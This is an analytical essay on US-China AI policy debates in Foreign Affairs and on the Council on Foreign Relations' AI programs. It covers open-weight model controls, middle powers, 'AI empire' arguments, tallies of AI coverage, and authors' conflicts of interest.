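Mallaby had argued in the New York Times that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China. He was milder in the interview, where he said he did not oppose them as such and was happy for the United States to be more powerful than China. He objects that Washington is concentrating on the wrong danger. He thinks deterrence could contain the risk of war between two AI powers, as it did in the Cold War, and he worries more about criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Mallaby put China eight months behind the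 American frontier and said that even a fifteen-month gap would not change the problem. He said a Chinese company will soon have a model like Mythos and, if current practice continues, will release it as an open-weight model.

Mallaby illustrates the use of an off switch with a cyberattack in Mexico, in which the attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Once the companies knew about the attack, they could cut off the attackers' access, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model. He therefore wants the United States and China to agree on limits for dangerous open-weight models. If Beijing demands more chips in return, he would give up some of the chip controls. He cites as a precedent the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers negotiated only a few years after the Cuban missile crisis.

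His best argument is about timing. If export controls delay China by a year or two, they delay the release of a dangerous model, but they do not prevent it. A lasting agreement could. There are several difficulties, though:

- China benefits from giving its models away, so it may want a high price to stop. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, called such releases a tremendous source of influence.
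- Companies elsewhere release open-weight models too, including Meta, as Mallaby admits. A deal between two governments would have to bind all of them.
- More chips would help China build the dangerous models sooner. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States could not take the chips back.

Mallaby's claim that a stronger China might make war less likely is weaker. He noted that the United States used atomic bombs only while it had a monopoly on them. But it kept that monopoly for four years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki without using another bomb. Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked, which is often hard after a cyberattack.

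The two men are closer on diplomacy than Mallaby suggested. He attributed to Sullivan and other Biden officials the view that China cheats and that talking to it is useless. But Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that his approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry through intensive diplomacy. They disagree over whether chips should be part of the bargain. Sullivan and Feldman's framework suggests that the answer depends on how China catches up. They say chip controls become "essentially useless" if superintelligence is possible and China builds a good alternative to American computing hardware. If Chinese companies rely on distillation or theft, the case for controls is weaker than in other scenarios, but they still buy time.

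Events since the interview have strengthened Mallaby's warning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, reportedly the first open-weight model to beat proprietary rivals on a major coding benchmark, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*. Washington accused the company of building on American intellectual property. If that is true, keeping more chips from China would not have solved the problem on its own.

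In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, written for the rival magazine Foreign Policy, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked for something between a treaty and no talks. He pointed out that the two countries do not yet agree on AI's most serious risks, but thought they could still cooperate without trust or consensus. He thought an agreement limited to what both sides accept today would be better than doing nothing.

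### Countries without a frontier model

Most governments take no part in such talks. In *The AI Divide*, published on February 10, 2026, Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht, who also work at Carnegie, estimated that the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers and have 90 percent of its computing power. They worried about "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which are rich or capable enough to use AI widely but cannot build frontier models alone. These countries could suffer job losses and cybercrime whether or not they share in the benefits, and Washington or Beijing could cut them off.

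Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three ways to keep access. A country can ally itself with one power, as Britain seems to be doing, but then it depends on that power's goodwill. It can court both, as Malaysia does, until the two demand that it choose. Or it can try to build its own frontier models, at the risk of spending a fortune on models that are still slightly behind. Whichever it chooses, a middle power also needs something to bargain with. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, because every maker of advanced chips needs its machines and continuing technical help. Data are less useful, since a country that has sold its data once may have nothing left to sell.

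They advised Washington to make alliance more attractive by not threatening to withhold access to AI. Four months later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Days later the Chinese company Zhipu released a near-frontier open-weight model. Washington later lifted the restriction, but Ng said it had pushed many countries to look for AI that nobody could take away.

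Open-weight models have no off switch, which makes them dangerous in a criminal's hands but also attractive to a government that fears being cut off, and this complicates Mallaby's proposal. A downloaded model keeps working even if it slowly falls behind, so Winter-Levy and Leicht are only partly right that countries cannot stockpile AI. Mallaby's solution is to give other countries their own off switches if they set up responsible AI safety institutes. He also has less faith in ASML as a bargaining chip. He said the Dutch company was reluctant to join Biden's controls on China and gave way because it depended so heavily on the American market.

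### Who can pay for an AI empire?

In an essay of October 20, 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson of Stanford's Hoover Institution, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described the same dependence as a form of empire (Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, 2026). They argued that AI had made scarce resources decisive again. Software companies could once copy their products at almost no cost, but frontier AI needs enormous amounts of energy, minerals, chips and money. Poorer countries supply some of the minerals and the low-paid workers who label training data. A few companies in the United States and China then sell the finished models back to the rest of the world.

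The three authors define an empire as power over peoples who have not clearly consented. That makes "empire" a strong word here, because a government that rents an American model has signed a contract. The authors answer that Britain's power in the nineteenth century came less from the land it ruled than from its control of coaling stations, canals, telegraph cables and finance. Someone who controls AI models can likewise raise the price or end the service overnight.

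In the October essay, Schmidt and his co-authors suggest that who can afford the race might matter more than who reaches AGI first. This is notable because *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes Schmidt as the person who did most to shape Washington's new consensus, including the belief that the first country to reach AGI will probably win. The essay warns that empires usually fall because defending them becomes too expensive. It argues that a great power can manage only two of three things: a technological lead, military commitments around the world and generous welfare at home. The United States has better chips and models but an aging power grid, while China has plenty of electricity but lacks the best chips. Both rely on large debts. American interest payments in 2024 came to about $881 billion, slightly more than the defense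 budget.

Their main historical example is HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship of 1906 that made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could compete from a more equal start, and Britain had to spend far more on its navy just as it was introducing old-age pensions. The example is less discouraging than they suggest, because Britain paid for both and still had the larger fleet in 1914. The economist Andrew Watt objected to their treatment of debt, writing that debts in a country's own currency are a reason for prudent policy but are "not a crushing burden." He thought they should have separated financial limits from limits on real resources. By that standard, America's shortage of electricity is a better argument than its interest bill, because Washington can borrow dollars more easily than it can build a power grid.

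In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an arms control agreement. The October essay still presents such an agreement as a way to reduce the danger of war, especially over Taiwan and its chip factories. According to the summary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, the essay proposes limits on models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, with a safety threshold before release, but acknowledges that supervision would be difficult. The same page has a Chinese translation, whose introduction calls the description of China as an "empire" ideologically biased. A Russian translation, *Гегемония в кредит* ("Hegemony on Credit"), followed on December 3. Its subtitle warns that America may exhaust itself in the struggle for leadership, although the essay gives the same warning about China.

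## How many AI essays, by whom, and the Council's own AI work

Between January 12 and February 13, 2026, Foreign Affairs published at least four essays on AI: Kahl on the myth of the AI race, Sullivan and Feldman on eight possible futures, Winter-Levy and Leicht on middle powers, and Elbaum and Mallaby on the AI trilemma. That is a lot for five weeks, but showing that coverage rose after ChatGPT would require counting essays over comparable periods before and after November 2022. The surviving evidence is too patchy for that, though it supports a few smaller findings.

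### Counting episodes and essays

The longest continuous record is the magazine's podcast, *The Foreign Affairs Interview*. The table gives a strict count of episodes whose published descriptions make AI the main subject, and a loose count of episodes whose descriptions mention AI or ChatGPT at all.

| Period | Episodes | Mainly about AI | Mention AI or ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2022 to April 20, 2023 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
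| October 19, 2023 to January 25, 2024 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| May 22 to July 24, 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| July 31, 2025 to June 4, 2026 | 46 | 1 | 4 |
| June 11 to August 13, 2026 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The first row comes from the Foreign Affairs feed and starts a month after ChatGPT appeared, so the table has no data from before ChatGPT. It also has two long gaps, from late April to mid-October 2023 and from February 2024 to mid-May 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR 2025* (2025), the podcast went weekly in April 2025, so the yearly number of AI episodes could have risen even if the editors' interest in AI had not. For these reasons the table gives no growth rate.

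The three episodes that pass the strict rule are interviews with Michèle Flournoy in November 2023, Ben Buchanan in November 2025 and Sebastian Mallaby in July 2026. The last three rows cover fifteen continuous months, in which 2 of 66 episodes were mainly about AI. The final row's three mentions in ten episodes could easily be chance, but they may be the start of an increase. In the summer of 2026, Foreign Affairs also ran interviews with Jen Easterly, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and with Paul Scharre on drones, AI and the future of war.

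The weekly podcast is also a poor guide to what the essays cover. The feed reproduced by Foreign Affairs lists ten episodes from January and February 2026, when the four AI essays were coming out, and none of the descriptions mentions AI. The episodes covered Iran, Venezuela, Greenland, Ukraine, China and migration.

AI essays can also be counted by print issue. The November/December 2023 issue of Foreign Affairs (2023) contains nine main essays, two of them on AI: "AI Is Already at War," by Flournoy, and "The Coming AI Economic Revolution," by James Manyika and Michael Spence. The centennial issue of Foreign Affairs (2022), published just before ChatGPT's release, had at least one, by Farrell and colleagues. The March/April issue of Foreign Affairs (2023) put technology on its cover, with essays by Eric Schmidt, Lant Pritchett and Dan Wang whose titles refer to innovation, robots and a "hidden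 tech revolution" but not to AI. Only the November/December contents list is complete, so these issues cannot establish a trend. The magazine had also published earlier pieces on AI. At a Council event in 2023, Helen Toner recalled that her first piece for the magazine, in 2018, reviewed a book by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee and questioned his comparison of China with the United States.

The evidence on framing is a little better. The next table lists 17 AI essays that the magazine published between June 2023 and October 2026, each under its main framing. Essays that criticize the idea of a race still count as competition.

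| Main framing | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Toner, Xiao and Ding; Flournoy | Kahl ("America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now"); Horowitz and Plumb; Kahl and Mitre; Buchanan and Collins; Kahl ("The Myth of the AI Race"); Sullivan and Feldman; Winter-Levy and Leicht; Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt |
| Catastrophic risk | Anderljung and Scharre | None |
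| Governance | Bremmer and Suleyman; Kissinger and Allison; Nelson | Elbaum and Mallaby |
| Other | Manyika and Spence (economic growth); Elbaum and Panter (weapons) | None |

Competition is the main framing of two of the eight earlier essays and eight of the nine later ones. Some of these classifications are debatable. Winter-Levy and Leicht, for example, write mostly about countries that are not in the race, but reclassifying their essay would still leave seven of nine. The bigger problem is that these are prominent essays, not a random sample, and essays about the race with China may attract more attention. Some later authors also discuss catastrophe. Sullivan and Feldman write about losing control of a superintelligence, and Mallaby worries about criminals with powerful models, but they treat these as problems that a country must handle while it competes.

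### Who writes the essays

At least 10 of the 17 essays in the sample have an author who had worked for the US government. These authors include Kissinger, Flournoy, Nelson and Scharre, who once drafted Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Six of the nine essays from 2025 and 2026 have an author who served under Biden. None has an author known for serving under Trump, although Trump's government was making AI policy at the time. The magazine publishes former Trump officials on other subjects, such as Robert Lighthizer on trade and Robert O'Brien on foreign policy in general.

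Company leaders are fewer, but their interests are more direct. Some former officials and scholars also had something to gain or defend.

| Author | Position when writing | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Inflection AI | His essay would give AI companies a formal role in diplomacy |
| James Manyika | Senior vice president at Google | Google sells the technology whose economic promise he described |
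| Michèle Flournoy | Managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consulting company | Clients that sell technology to the Pentagon would gain if it adopted AI faster |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google and an investor in AI | His investments depend partly on government policy toward AI |
| Jake Sullivan | Former national security adviser | He had a record on export controls to defend |
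| Sebastian Mallaby | Council fellow | His book about DeepMind was about to come out |

An author's interests do not predict the author's position. Schmidt's 2026 essay warns that the AI race could exhaust the countries running it, and Sullivan's says that chip controls would be useless in some futures. The most striking case is Toner's June 2023 essay, which rejected a warning about regulation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time and also worked at a Georgetown University research center.

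Suleyman's interests are harder to judge. Strict safety rules would cost his company money, but they might cost a smaller rival more. At the Council event in 2023 he called himself "a big fan" of the European Union's approach and said developers should tightly restrict how far AI systems can act on their own. Inflection had already signed the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments. He acknowledged that companies were in some respects already doing what they had committed to, so signing required little change.

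The remaining authors, including Anderljung, Allison and Winter-Levy, come mostly from think tanks and universities. People there have more time than officials to examine a problem, and less need to defend a past decision or a product.

Several kinds of author are rare or missing:

- **Technical safety researchers.** Elbaum is a computer scientist, but no author in the sample was known mainly for research on making advanced models safe or controllable. Anderljung and Scharre had to describe that work from outside.
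- **Critics of the industry.** Nelson comes closest, with her emphasis on civil rights. Ferguson and his co-authors mention low-paid workers who label data, but one of the three used to run Google.
- **Authors from most of the world.** A few worked in Britain, but none wrote from China, India, Africa or Latin America. On other subjects the magazine had no trouble finding foreign authors. In the year to June 2026 they included Taiwan's foreign minister and the chair of its main opposition party.

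There is a good case for the authors the magazine chooses. Former officials know which agency could enforce a rule and how long it would take. Buchanan had worked on AI policy inside the White House, and Flournoy knows how slowly the Pentagon buys software. Company leaders know things about unreleased models that outsiders can only guess at. An essay may also be more likely to persuade the government with a former national security adviser's name on it.

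The drawback is that people with similar careers tend to leave out the same questions. Authors who spent years in the White House or the Pentagon naturally ask what Washington should do to keep its lead. A safety researcher might ask whether anyone can control the systems, and an Indian official might ask why two countries should decide who gets them. Conflicts of interest are easier to deal with than missing questions, because an editor can disclose a conflict. Foreign Affairs did so in some cases. It named Flournoy's consulting company in its podcast notes, and it said that Kurtz-Phelan had once worked for Sullivan at the State Department.

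### The Council's AI programs

The Council on Foreign Relations' AI archive, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has 217 items. In the year to June 2026 the Council hired nine fellows, three of them for AI or closely related work: Vinh Nguyen as senior fellow for AI, Tony Oweke as research fellow for AI, and Chris McGuire as senior fellow for China and emerging technology. Its fellows briefed Congress on export controls and on what AI means for national security.

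That year the Council also started LEAD AI, a program under Kat Duffy, its senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy. It brings together executives, technology companies, officials and civil society groups to find and spread ways of deploying AI that "strengthen democratic principles." LEAD AI helped organize dinners for executives in charge of adopting AI at their companies. With the Council's program for younger members, it began a monthly series on frontier AI that covered how to measure models, threats from AI, military and intelligence uses, and China's progress. It also held events on quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

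LEAD AI's stated aim differs from the concerns of Anderljung and Scharre, who wanted a regulator to decide whether a company could release a frontier model at all. A program about deployment mostly deals with what happens after that decision. The two are compatible, because a government could require licenses for the most dangerous models and still encourage hospitals or courts to use safe ones. But a project that succeeds by spreading good uses of AI gives its staff less reason to ask which models should never be released. The monthly series does cover threats, so the program has not ignored the question.

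The Council's best-known recent work on technology policy is closer to the magazine's later essays. In March 2025 it launched a task force on economic security, chaired by Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary; Justin Muzinich, a deputy treasury secretary under Trump; and James Taiclet, the chief executive of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Its report came out that November with the subtitle *Winning the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies*. The task force briefed nearly thirty members of Congress, and several of its recommendations were included in draft bills. The report covered more than AI, but its subtitle uses the language of a race that Kahl, Mallaby and others were criticizing in the magazine at about the same time.

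The Council also takes its members to meet the companies. In December 2024, participants in its annual symposium in the San Francisco Bay Area could visit OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time. A year later, the choices included Meta and Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was one of the main speakers that year. Nvidia and Google hosted an "AI boot camp" for major donors. Members can learn a lot from such visits, though the companies choose what to show them. The Council also invites critics of the large technology companies, including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who spoke there about cybersecurity and privacy.

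More than one hundred companies pay for corporate membership, which starts at $50,000. The program brought in $6.5 million in fiscal 2025. Companies at the $50,000 level can get half off sponsored content in *Foreign Affairs*, which the magazine's marketing team can help produce. At $100,000, the benefits include a free print advertisement in the magazine, half off another, and online advertising worth more than $20,000. The issue with Manyika's essay carried advertisements for Google (his employer), Palantir, and *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman's book about AI.

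### Links between the Council and the magazine

The clearest link is that Council fellows write for the magazine. Mallaby and Elbaum wrote for it together, and Elbaum also wrote with Jonathan Panter. The Council's AI archive has an item by Elbaum and Panter and another by Michael Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, and both pairs had also written for the magazine. Horowitz appears in 5 of the 13 bylines the archive displays. The magazine's interview with Mallaby later reappeared on *The Spillover*, the Council podcast he co-hosts. Fellows also write for the magazine on other subjects, and the Council's president, Michael Froman, contributed an essay on trade in 2025. Foreign Affairs told listeners about his job when it described its interview with him.

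Two authors in the November/December 2023 issue, Manyika and Flournoy, have also been directors of the Council. Manyika left the board in the year to June 2025. He and two other departing directors had served a combined thirty years, so he was very probably a director when his essay came out. Flournoy was on the board by July 2025, but she may not yet have been a director in 2023. The masthead of another issue of Foreign Affairs lists her on the magazine's own board of advisers, but the masthead of the issue with her essay does not.

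Jami Miscik, who chaired the advisers in 2023, was a vice chairman of the Council by 2025, and three of the other fifteen advisers were Council directors. Ruth Porat, the president of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, was also a director. This doesn't show what the advisers do or whether they see essays before publication.

Some Foreign Affairs editors and writers have also gone on to work or speak at the Council. Stuart Reid, one of the magazine's two executive editors in 2023, later joined the Council's think tank. Soon after the August 2023 essays appeared, Froman chaired a discussion with Bremmer, Suleyman and Toner for an audience in the room and about 350 people online. The transcript is in the Council's *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. Froman said the three had recently written for "our very own Foreign Affairs" and that the Council wanted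 to connect technology with foreign policy.

In that case the Council's discussion came after the magazine's essays and also went beyond them. Toner argued that existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields, with the aviation regulator covering aircraft and the drug regulator covering medical devices. She thought a single agency for all AI problems was "never going to work," and Suleyman strongly agreed. Both accepted that existing agencies would leave gaps, and the frontier models that Anderljung and Scharre wanted to license could fall into one.

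In the Council on Foreign Relations' annual report for fiscal 2025, Council president Froman called Foreign Affairs an "editorially independent pillar of the Council's effort to meet the moment," which claims independence for the magazine but also gives it a part in the Council's plans. The report lists the magazine's chief revenue officer among the Council's officers but not its editor, Kurtz-Phelan, which fits an arrangement in which the Council helps run the business and leaves the essays to him. The Council's communications staff also promote the essays to journalists.

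The chairman, David Rubenstein, wrote that the Council takes no institutional positions. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) repeats this in a note for *The Spillover* and attributes opinions on the show to its hosts and guests. The task force's report is consistent with this policy if it represents only the task force's views. But an institution can influence a debate without taking a position, through the fellows it hires, the speakers it invites and the companies its members visit.

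These links include no evidence that the Council directed the magazine's AI coverage, such as an editor's account of being told to commission or drop an essay. A shared network explains most of them just as well, because the Council and the magazine both look for prominent people in American foreign policy, and a limited number of those people know about AI. The two also gave the subject different amounts of attention. In the year to June 2026, the Council hired its AI fellows, launched LEAD AI and repeatedly put AI on conference programs. The magazine's podcast released 53 episodes in the same period, and only the interview with Buchanan was mainly about AI.
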